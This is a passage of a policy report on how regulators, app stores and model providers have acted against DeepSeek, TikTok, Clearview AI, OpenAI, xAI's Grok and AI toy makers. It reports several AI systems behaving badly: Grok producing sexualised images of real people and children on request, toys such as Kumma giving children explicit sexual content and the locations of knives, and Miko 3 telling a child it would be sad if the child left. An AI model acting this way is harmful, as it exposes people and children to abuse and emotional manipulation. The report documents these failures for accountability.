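Congress put far more pressure on the stores over TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. An April 2024 law gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business. After that, an app store that distributed or updated TikTok, or a company that hosted it, faced a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who had access as a result. TikTok claimed about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum penalty was about $850 billion.

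The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and Apple and Google removed TikTok the following night, just before the deadline. TikTok shut down its American service for about half a day, then restored it after Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised to give it more time. On 20 January he ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days.

Apple and Google still kept the app out of their stores until 13 February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi had assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. They had reason to be cautious, because an executive order does not repeal a law and a later government might have sued them over those weeks. Americans who already had TikTok kept using it. The company also put an Android version on its website for side-loading, but iPhone owners who had deleted the app had no such option.

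Trump postponed the deadline several more times. On 22 January 2026 a joint venture led by Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi took over the American service, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The removal had lasted less than four weeks, and it is hard to separate its effect from that of a year of bargaining between Washington and Beijing. The law's effect on the stores was much clearer, because Apple and Google complied under threat of ruinous fines despite an informal promise from the incoming president.

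### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, an AI company from Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 when its free chatbot rose to the top of Apple's US App Store. The company stored users' questions on servers in China and had no office in the EU. Privacy authorities across Europe began making inquiries, and Italy's Garante, which had blocked ChatGPT for several weeks in 2023, acted first.

On 28 January the Garante asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it kept them. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* records that the app had gone from both stores. But the website still worked, and people with accounts could log in. The Garante therefore ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop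 processing the data of people in Italy.

DeepSeek's legal position was weak, because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer a service to people in the EU. A website that Italians can open is not quite enough on its own to show this, but Italians had also been able to download the app until days before. The Berlin regulator later had better evidence, because the app worked in German and had a German description in the German app stores.

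The order added little to what DeepSeek had already done. It bound two companies with an address in Beijing and did not require Italian internet providers to block the website. The Garante mentioned fines and criminal penalties for disobedience, but Italy would have had to enforce them in China. The ban was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a survey of the regulatory response by the legal researchers Christakis and Raj (2026).

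Since then, DeepSeek has seemed willing to comply when a demand is specific and easy to meet. On 14 February 2025 it published an additional privacy notice for European users that gave the legal grounds for each use of their data and listed their rights. On 21 May the Greek privacy authority ordered it to appoint a representative in the EU, and within a week it had named Prighter, a Vienna firm that does this for many foreign companies. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a separate case over missing warnings that the chatbot can make things up, and closed it around the end of 2025 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings.

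### Ten weeks in South Korea

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025 without a local representative, so the country's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) sent its questions by email. The PIPC soon found that the app was passing data to other companies, including the full text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a ByteDance cloud business. Users had not agreed to this, and the privacy policy didn't mention it.

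DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had neglected Korean privacy law when it launched worldwide. The commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service while making improvements, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company accepted. The app left the Korean stores on the evening of 15 February. Silicon UK's *South Korea Suspends DeepSeek From App Stores* noted that installed copies still worked and that anyone could still use the chatbot in a browser. The PIPC could only advise those users not to type in personal information.

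Most of the changes came before the commission published its findings. On 17 March DeepSeek let users keep their prompts out of AI training. On 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean, and on 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine. It also fixed some security flaws and added an age check, because children under 14 had been able to sign up even though its rules excluded them.

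The PIPC issued its findings on 24 April and told DeepSeek to delete the prompts that Volcano Engine had received and to appoint a domestic representative. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explains that the company had ten days to accept these recommendations. If it did, they would count as an official correction order, and it would have to report on how it had carried them out. Nam Seok, who ran the commission's investigations, said DeepSeek could then decide when to resume downloads. It resumed them on 28 April, a little over ten weeks after the suspension.

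Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the company had accepted the recommendations only partially, though Christakis and Raj treat the case as a success. The commission planned to check on DeepSeek at least twice a year, which should eventually show whether it complied in ways outsiders can't see, such as deleting the prompts.

Still, the PIPC got much more from DeepSeek than the Garante did. Christakis and Raj suggest that the PIPC had a reputation for tough enforcement, having ordered a company to destroy AI models in a case involving Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service. They also think Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek than any single European country. The PIPC's reputation is a plausible reason but can't be the whole explanation, because the PIPC would have had as much trouble as the Garante in collecting a fine from Hangzhou.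 The idea that Korea mattered more is a guess about the company's plans.

A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek could satisfy the PIPC more easily than the Garante. The PIPC recommended a temporary suspension and told the company what it had to do to return, which did not include ending the storage of Koreans' chats in China. The Garante imposed a ban without an end date two days after it sent its first questions, partly because DeepSeek stored data in China. DeepSeek, which reportedly had fewer than 200 employees, could rewrite a policy and add a setting within weeks, but moving its European data out of China would have been a much bigger job.

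The gap between the Korean and European versions of the service may also have narrowed since. Christakis and Raj wrote that DeepSeek offered Europeans no clear way to opt out of AI training. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, an article by Christakis for privacy professionals, says the privacy policy includes a right to opt out and that users can turn off the use of their data for training in the settings.

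### Berlin's notices to Apple and Google

Berlin's privacy commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected to the storage in China. On 6 May 2025 her office gave DeepSeek a choice of removing its apps from the German stores, ending the transfer of data to China or meeting the legal conditions for it. The third option was hardly realistic. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so DeepSeek would have had to show that its users' data were protected there to European standards, including from the Chinese authorities.

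DeepSeek did not comply. Kamp could have fined it, but according to The Edge Singapore (2025), she chose not to because she could not have enforced a fine in China. The company had named its Vienna representative a month before, but a representative mainly handles correspondence and holds none of the company's money.

On 27 June her office reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) said it had coordinated the step with the authorities of three other German states. DeepSeek had withdrawn the app itself in Italy and South Korea, so Berlin was the first of the three regulators to ask the stores to remove it. heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* pointed out that a block would have been new, because the usual penalty for breaking the GDPR is a fine.

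The notices relied on Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It requires companies that host other people's content to let anyone, including a data protection authority, report illegal content. The Act's definition of illegal content includes information about an unlawful service, which may cover an app's page in a store.

Apple and Google had to confirm receipt of the notice, examine it promptly and objectively, and tell the authority their decision and how to contest it. They did not have to remove the app.

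A notice can still have legal consequences. Under the DSA, a host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can lose this protection if it leaves the content up after receiving a well-founded notice. A notice counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice about a listing for a stolen passport would meet that test, but one about a dispute over data flows between a Chinese company and its contractors probably wouldn't.

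Losing the protection might not have exposed the stores to much liability, because somebody would still have had to show that Apple or Google was legally responsible for what DeepSeek did with its users' chats. That risk was small and uncertain compared with $5,000 per user.

Google answered "We don't intend to remove the app", according to Pulse-Z, a European news site for young people, and Apple had not replied by August. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht 2025* (annual report) records that both companies had refused by the end of the year. The office planned to file complaints under Article 20 of the DSA, which requires a platform to reconsider its decision. If these failed, it could go to an outside dispute settlement body under Article 21, but that body's decision would not bind the platform.

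As of early December 2026, neither the office nor the stores appear to have announced the outcome of the complaints. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commissioner issued a notice to Apple and Google* lists nothing after the notices of June 2025. There is no sign that either store has removed DeepSeek in Germany, so the request of May 2025 seems to have had no visible effect for users there so far.

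### Apple and Google as judges

Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble and the survey's first author, has been the main critic of the Berlin notices. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his objection that such notices turn Apple and Google into "quasi-judicial arbiters" of complicated privacy disputes. A regulator's fine or order goes to the company accused of breaking the law, which can appeal to a court. With a notice, the decision falls to a store's legal department, which has its own reasons to keep or drop an app. Decisions could also differ between countries, so an app could be legal in Vienna and illegal in Berlin without any court having ruled on it.

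He also doubts Berlin's legal case, which rested on the GDPR's rules for transfers to countries outside the EU. According to guidelines from the board of European privacy authorities, a foreign company that collects data directly from people in the EU is not making such a transfer. When a student in Hamburg types a question into DeepSeek, the text goes straight to the company in China, and nobody in Europe sends it on. Christakis thinks the GDPR's other duties, such as keeping data secure, still apply to DeepSeek, and the Garante had relied on some of these.

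Berlin has a possible reply, though it doesn't spell it out in its annual report. It accused DeepSeek of passing data to Chinese data processors, meaning contractors that handle data for the company. Handing data to a separate company may well be a transfer even if collecting it is not. The argument could go either way, and a specialist would need some time to settle it. That supports Christakis's main point, because under the DSA a store is expected to act on faults it can recognise without such an analysis.

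The regulator defends the notice mainly on practical grounds. In its annual report, it calls the notice a "pragmatic" way to deal with serious violations by using the EU's digital laws together, and says it had explained in detail why the transfers were illegal. On this view, the stores didn't have to investigate because a data protection authority had already done so. The regulator had also asked DeepSeek first and could not collect a fine. Its critics should explain what else it could have done for users in Germany.

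If a foreign company has no base in the EU and refuses to cooperate, Christakis would let authorities send the app stores a binding order under Article 9 of the DSA, which the stores could challenge in court. His proposal would put the decision back with regulators and judges. But Article 9 mainly sets out what such an order must contain and how a platform must respond. The power to give the order has to come from another law, and the GDPR's enforcement powers are aimed at companies that handle the personal data in question, while Apple and Google only supply the app. Berlin may therefore have lacked the power to issue the kind of order Christakis prefers, in which case lawmakers would have to create it.

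A December 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court would probably not have helped Berlin much with DeepSeek. In *Russmedia*, the court held an online marketplace responsible under the GDPR for personal data in an advertisement that a user had posted. Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe’s Rules for Online Speech* argues that people can now use data protection claims to avoid the DSA's notice procedure. But that advertisement contained the victim's data, while DeepSeek's app store page contains none of its users' chats.

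Even a binding decision against a company with an office in Europe can take years to have any effect. Ireland's privacy authority ruled that TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China broke the GDPR, but an Irish court suspended the authority's measures while it reviewed the case. In December 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) told users that TikTok was still sending their data to countries including China. Apple and Google could reasonably ask why they should settle a question about DeepSeek that a court was still considering for TikTok.

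### Apps that Apple removed in 2026

Apple has been quicker to act when it faced legal action itself or when an app endangered children. In July 2026 it removed several apps that use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people. Pal (2026) reports in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* that the removals followed legal action accusing Apple of letting such tools stay in its store. In November it removed Talkie, a chatbot from the Chinese company MiniMax, over child safety concerns. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Pulls MiniMax AI Chatbot From App Store Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026), Talkie lets users chat with companions, often with romantic undertones.

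Like Wildec's dating apps, these products have faults that a store can see by opening them, and they attract bad publicity. DeepSeek's app looks like any other chatbot, and the Berlin regulator objects to something that happens on a server Apple's reviewers never see. Regulators who want an app removed for this kind of reason will probably need a law that penalizes stores for keeping it.

### Government phones and other countries

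Many governments have restricted DeepSeek on their own equipment, which they can do without an app store's consent. In January 2025 the US Defense Department blocked it on its network after employees had used it for about two days. Belgium, Australia, Canada and others restricted it on official devices. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove it, including apps built on its AI (Mehrotra, 2026, *The US has banned DeepSeek from federal agencies*). *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the order does not affect private computers or personal use, and that apps from other companies will be hard to track.

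Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation has kept DeepSeek's share low in Europe and North America, but the evidence for this is weak. Europeans could use ChatGPT and other chatbots instead, and DeepSeek stayed available in the German app stores. A comparison of its use in Italy and Germany would be better evidence, but neither regulator appears to have published one.

Elsewhere, regulators' decisions have mattered much less. Microsoft researchers estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. In several regions, DeepSeek appears to come preinstalled on Chinese phones, including Huawei's. Downloads of its models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, rose by 960% in the nine months after January 2025. Those downloads don't go through an app store.

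## Orders and fines against American AI companies: Clearview AI, OpenAI and xAI

The Berlin regulator chose not to fine DeepSeek because it could not have collected the money in China. European regulators have the same problem with Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police forces. Five of them have fined it, and there is no public sign that it has paid any of the fines. OpenAI, by contrast, changed ChatGPT within a month of an Italian order in 2023. X, Elon Musk's social network, made promises about the chatbot Grok within about three weeks after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it in January 2026.

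### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview copies pictures of faces from websites and social media and stores a numerical description of each one. A police officer uploads a photo and gets back similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. Like the GDPR, from which it grew, British privacy law covers foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour. Five regulators decided that Clearview broke these laws:

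| Country | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 9 March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 23 May 2022 | just over £7.5 million |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 20 October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in May 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | 3 September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for continued violations |

European fines against Clearview AI total roughly €100 million. The GDPR normally caps fines at €20 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so Italy, Greece and France had little room to go higher.

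The regulators also ordered Clearview to delete its pictures of their countries' residents. The company told the French regulator that it could not tell from a photo whether someone was French. It did not formally object to the Dutch decision, so it lost the right to appeal, and its chief lawyer called the fine unenforceable. He is probably right, because Clearview has no known office or seizable assets in the EU, and an American court would very probably refuse to help collect the fine.

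Americans who sued Clearview at home did better. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave them a 23% stake in the company, worth about $50 million at the time. They took shares because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment. Even a European regulator with full power to collect from the company might therefore have recovered only part of its fine.

Regulators can also act against Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using the service, and the Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that using it was illegal. Such measures help keep European police from using Clearview, but they don't affect its database, because the company can copy a Dutch woman's holiday photos and sell searches of them in Texas without having any Dutch customers.

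Canada got a similar result. Clearview stopped serving Canadian customers in July 2020, while four privacy commissioners were investigating it, but it would not agree to stop collecting images of Canadians' faces or to delete the ones it had.

### The British case on jurisdiction

Clearview appealed against the British fine. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction. *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, a note from the London barristers' chambers 11KBW, explains that the First-tier Tribunal found Clearview's activities to be within the law's territorial reach but outside its subject matter. This was because Clearview's customers were police and security bodies of foreign states, and the tribunal did not think British privacy law governed what those states do.

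The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. The ICO won on three of its four grounds, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, and regained its power to fine Clearview. The judges did not decide whether Clearview had broken the law. A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* notes that the lower tribunal must now hear that part of the case.

Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the dispute using the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO. The judges first have to decide whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour. If it does, the charity argues, the appeal fails. If it doesn't, the court must decide whether Clearview's work is closely enough related to its customers' monitoring, and whether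 serving foreign governments puts that work outside the law's scope. On the last point, Privacy International argues that only states, not their private contractors, can claim the protection given to states.

Clearview denies that its technology monitors behaviour, and a single search does match only one face at one moment. But the search can return pictures from many years that show where a person has been and with whom, and an officer can repeat it later. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company also told the court that an order to delete data could end its business. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

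Even if the ICO wins, it would not collect the £7.5 million fine, because Clearview has no presence in Britain and no British police clients, as DAC Beachcroft points out. The judgment will matter more for other foreign companies that collect pictures of British people and have an office or a bank account in London.

### Pursuing the executives

When the Dutch authority announced its fine, chairman Aleid Wolfsen said it would investigate whether it could also fine Clearview's managers personally. He argued that directors are liable if they know their company is violating the GDPR, could stop it and don't. GDPR fines target organisations, so a claim against an individual depends largely on national law.

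In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Under Austrian law, some deliberate misuse of personal data is a crime punishable by prison. The United States would probably not extradite anyone, because extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. But a warrant would make it risky for managers to travel to Europe, for example to a trade fair. Managers would also remain personally liable after leaving the company. One example is Hoan Ton-That, the co-founder who was chief executive when most of the fines were imposed and who stepped down in December 2024.

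So far this is mostly theory. Neither the Dutch inquiry nor the Austrian complaint appears to have produced a penalty or a charge.

### ChatGPT's month out of Italy

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI, which had no recognised establishment in the EU, cut off Italian users itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would "of course defer" to the Italian government, though he thought the company was following the law (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023).

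The Garante then told OpenAI exactly how to get back. According to the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), the company had until 30 April to do the following:

- publish a clear notice about its use of personal data, where people would see it before signing up;
- ask new and returning users to confirm their age;
- stop claiming that its contract with users justified training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
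- let people have false statements about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased;
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data for training.

Two requirements had later deadlines. OpenAI had until 15 May to run an information campaign on Italian radio and television and in newspapers, and until 30 September to start verifying users' ages rather than just asking for them.

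ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline there. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) lists the improvements, including a page that told users and non-users which personal data went into training. OpenAI also added an opt-out form and a "welcome back" page for Italians with links to the new notices. It said it could not correct false statements, so it offered to erase them. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI applied many of the changes across Europe, so users elsewhere benefited from an order that bound the company only in Italy.

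The Garante first prohibited OpenAI from using Italians' data, then accepted better notices and some new forms while it continued to investigate whether the training was legal. These changes did not require OpenAI to retrain its model or remove anyone's data from it.

### A fine that OpenAI could have paid

The Garante ended the investigation with a €15 million fine, adopted on 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December. It accused OpenAI of failing to report the March 2023 breach, training its models without first establishing a legal basis, informing people poorly and lacking age checks. It also said OpenAI had not carried out the information campaign, and ordered a new one lasting six months. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period in question.

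OpenAI challenged the fine in a Rome court. In March 2025 the judge suspended it on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount from a bank or insurer, which OpenAI did in May. With that guarantee, the Garante would have been paid if it had won, unlike the regulators that fined Clearview.

The Garante lost for a different reason. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where that establishment is. OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so every national authority could act against it. It set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's base in the EU. The Garante had opened formal proceedings three weeks earlier and continued them.

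The Garante argued that Ireland's role covered only continuing violations, and that Italy could still punish violations OpenAI had completed before February 2024. Judge Damiana Colla rejected this argument in a judgment of 18 March 2026 (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). She relied on a 2019 opinion from the board of European privacy authorities, under which a pending case moves to the lead regulator unless a final decision already exists. She added that the Garante's distinction would force a court to examine the violations before knowing who could punish them. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Dublin.

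The judge annulled the whole decision without examining OpenAI's other nine objections, so no court has ruled on how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) treats this as effectively a defeat on the merits. That seems a little strong, because Ireland can still take up the questions, though it has given no public sign that it will do so soon. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the annulled decision was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI.

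A local presence makes a company easier to fine, but in the EU it can also take the case away from the regulator that cares most about it. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary probably gives the Irish regulator an easy way to collect a fine, but it also ended the Italian regulator's power to impose one.

### Blocking Grok

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Musk's AI company, which bought X in 2025. Around the end of that year, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photos, and it posted the results publicly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

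Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed the next day. Neither country needed xAI to respond, because local internet providers carry out network blocks and depend on government licences. The providers usually change their address lookup so that requests for the site's name no longer reach the site. Users can get around this with a different lookup service or a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country.

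Grok was especially hard to block because people could use it on its own website, in its own app and through an account inside X. Traffic to X is encrypted, so an internet provider can see that a phone is connected to X but not that its owner is asking Grok for a picture. To stop Grok there, a government has to block all of X or get X to switch the feature off. *The Guardian* reported within days that people in both countries could still use Grok.

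The blocks still gave the governments something to bargain with. Malaysia also appointed lawyers to begin legal proceedings, and restored access on 23 January after confirming that X had added safeguards (The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026). Indonesia restored access conditionally on 1 February. According to The News International's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*, X had given the Indonesian government a written commitment with concrete steps to prevent misuse. xAI had also told the Philippines, which had briefly restricted Grok too, that it would adapt the chatbot to the local market and exclude pornography completely. The trade magazine Marketing-Interactive quotes an official saying the Indonesian ministry "will not hesitate" to reimpose the ban.

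The blocks' effect on Grok itself is harder to judge. X had restricted image requests on its platform to paying subscribers on 9 January, a day before the first block. Around 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people on X to put them in revealing clothes. By then Britain had opened an investigation and California was starting one. X's promises to Indonesia and Malaysia can more safely be credited to the blocks, since both governments restored access only after receiving them.

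The safeguards were also incomplete. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok in the second half of January and found that it still produced sexualised pictures in most cases, even when they told it that the person had not agreed. Because these tests were run outside Indonesia and before 1 February, their results may not apply to users there after that date.

### The cases in Brussels, London and Paris

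The European Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok in late January 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Vergnolle, a legal scholar, still treated it as open on 3 December. The DSA requires very large platforms to report on their risks every year, and her main criticism is that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. If the Commission accepted the omission, any platform could avoid scrutiny of a chatbot by treating it as a separate product.

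She fears that the DSA will look weak if the Commission can't get results on images that are so plainly illegal. But ten months is not unusually slow. The Commission's earlier case against X, over its blue checkmarks and other matters, took two years and led to a €120 million fine in December 2025. X is asking the EU's General Court to annul that fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). X still submitted a plan for correcting the violations, which the Commission approved in July (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). X seems more willing to change its product than to accept that a foreign regulator may fine it.

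In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened its own investigation of X in January 2026. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, and in serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a service. *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) gave an update in mid-October, and Ofcom does not appear to have announced a penalty since.

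French prosecutors have pursued individuals. They searched X's Paris office in February 2026 and summoned Musk for questioning. Vergnolle cites a *Le Monde* report that prosecutors suspect him of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. X's French office gave investigators a place to search, which the Dutch authority never had with Clearview.

### Did the companies obey to keep their users?

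Companies seem to obey a foreign regulator when they want to keep their users in that country. The three cases fit this pattern. Clearview had no customers to lose in the countries that fined it, and it ignored the orders. By contrast, ChatGPT was popular in Italy, and Indonesia is one of X's largest markets by number of users. DeepSeek also fits. It told the Garante that it did not plan to enter the Italian market, and it left the ban in place.

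OpenAI can't have changed its sign-up process just to protect its Italian revenue, which was less than €1 million if the €15 million fine was nearly 20 times as large. It more likely feared that other countries would copy Italy, and regulators in France, Spain, Germany and Poland did open inquiries that spring. So the whole EU market was at stake, and a small country outside such a bloc could not pose the same threat.

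The cost of the remedy is a serious rival explanation. OpenAI had to write notices and build some forms, and X had to stop Grok from doing something most of its users never asked for. Clearview faced by far the most expensive demand, because it would have had to find and delete an unknown share of its database, which is the only thing it sells. Clearview was also the company with no local users, so these cases can't fully separate the two explanations.

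Two details suggest that both factors matter. Clearview gave up its Canadian customers in 2020 rather than agree to delete Canadians' faces, so having customers in a country did not make it accept a demand that threatened its business. The Garante says OpenAI made the changes it needed to get ChatGPT back but did not run the media campaign that was due two weeks later. The campaign would hardly have strained OpenAI's budget, but by mid-May Italians had ChatGPT again and the regulator had given up its best means of pressure.

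Bad publicity alone does not explain much. Clearview has had more of it than almost any other AI company since *The New York Times* described its database in January 2020, but it kept collecting faces. Its customers are police forces, which care more about whether the search works than about public opinion. Publicity probably did matter for Grok, because X first restricted the chatbot before any government had blocked it.

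Plans for a local office may have made OpenAI more cooperative. It created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's order, so it already planned to have an EU base and had reason to avoid starting with an open conflict. The date also weakens the Cross-Border Data Forum's view that pressure from regulators led AI companies to set up in Europe, at least as an explanation for OpenAI's decision to form the subsidiary. The case of X, which has long had a Dublin office, shows more clearly what a local office can add. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case was over by September without a fine.

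## Toys that run on AI models

X could restrict Grok on its own because one company controlled both the chatbot and the social network. But a toy that runs on an AI model usually depends on two companies, a maker, often Chinese, and a model provider, often American. In November 2025 OpenAI cut off the maker of Kumma, a talking teddy bear, a day after a consumer group published its tests of it. Kumma was back on sale within weeks. In 2026 California and New York banned toys of this kind, and Amazon removed several brands from its American shop.

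### How an AI toy works

Kumma is a stuffed bear with a small box zipped inside that holds a battery, a microphone and a loudspeaker. The box sends the child's words over the internet to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The model writes a reply, and the bear speaks it.

Older talking toys worked from a script. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) compares the new toys with Mattel's Hello Barbie of 2015, which picked the best match from thousands of prewritten lines. Mattel could read every line before the doll went on sale, but the maker of an AI toy can't, because the model generates a new answer each time.

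Toy makers usually rent a general AI model. More than 1,500 AI toy companies operate in China, and many of the best-known AI models are American. The toy Kumma, which costs $99 and ships from China, came with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and owners could switch to other models on a web page. FoloToy, the company behind it, is based in Singapore, according to Michigan Public (2025).

Parents often can't tell which model a toy uses. The American company Curio mentions OpenAI and Perplexity only in its privacy policy, as companies that may receive a child's information. Miko names no model on the packaging or product page of its Miko 3 robot. Fairplay and other groups complained about this in a letter to toy makers signed by 67 organisations and 42 individuals. Apitor's customers also had difficulty telling that its app contained a Chinese component.

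The AI providers' own rules are poorly suited to these toys. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it lets other companies build children's products on its models if they "keep minors safe".

### What the tests found

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, produced the report by Murray and colleagues. Its researchers bought four toys in 2025 and could fully test three, because the fourth could not hold an internet connection. They looked at inappropriate content, features that encourage children to keep playing, privacy and parental controls. They asked sensitive questions early in a conversation and again in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to five for Miko 3 and for Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot.

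| Toy | Advertised ages | Questions about dangerous objects | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok | 3–12 | Gave only the location of plastic bags | Kept to its limits |
| Miko 3 | 5–10 | Gave the location of plastic bags and matches | Could follow only a few prompts at a time |
| Kumma | None given | Gave the location of knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed sex in explicit detail |

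All three toys mostly avoided sex, drugs and violence in short exchanges. In a longer conversation, after a researcher introduced one sexual topic, the Kumma bear gave increasingly graphic answers that included practices the researcher had not mentioned. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

The researchers admitted that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. The answer about knives was also milder than the headlines suggested, since it came with advice to ask an adult. But raising new sexual topics is a serious fault in a toy bear, even if few children would trigger it. Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running a model from Mistral, a French company, so OpenAI's model was not the only problem.

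Some toys also resisted when a researcher tried to stop playing. Asked how it would feel if the user left, Miko 3 replied, "I would feel very sad if you went away". Another toy listened all the time and surprised the researchers by joining a conversation nearby. Storing conversations can also expose children's personal data. Cluley (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, reports that the toy maker Bondu left about 50,000 chat transcripts, including children's names and dates of birth, open to anyone with a Gmail account.

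These tests were small, and the toys did not always give the same answer twice, so the results show what a toy can say but not how often it says it. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews children's media, tried to measure the frequency in January 2026. It found more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable for children, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026). That figure depends on which questions the testers asked.

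When PIRG tested more toys in December 2025, the Alilo Smart AI Bunny explained sexual practices in long conversations, and OpenAI said it was looking into the maker, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The bunny failed again when PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the bunny and the $120 GoLabs AI Panda both gave sexually explicit answers, and that the panda also listed ten places to find knives. After about a year of bad publicity, the bunny had not been fixed, and Amazon and Walmart were still selling it.

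### OpenAI cuts off FoloToy

PIRG published its Kumma findings on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access the next day for breaking its rules. By contrast, Germany banned Cayla more than ten weeks after the Norwegian tests. FoloToy stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, welcomed this but called the removal of a single product "far from a systemic fix", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker*.

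Unlike a shop or customs officer, a model provider can affect toys that have already been sold. If it cuts off the maker, those toys stop answering unless the maker connects them to another model. FoloToy could do that fairly easily, because its Kumma bear already worked with several.

FoloToy's bear was on sale again by December. The National (2025) reported that the company had changed the toy after the audit. FoloToy told PIRG that it relied on its own filters, according to Particle News' *Expanded tests find AI toys deliver sexual content*.

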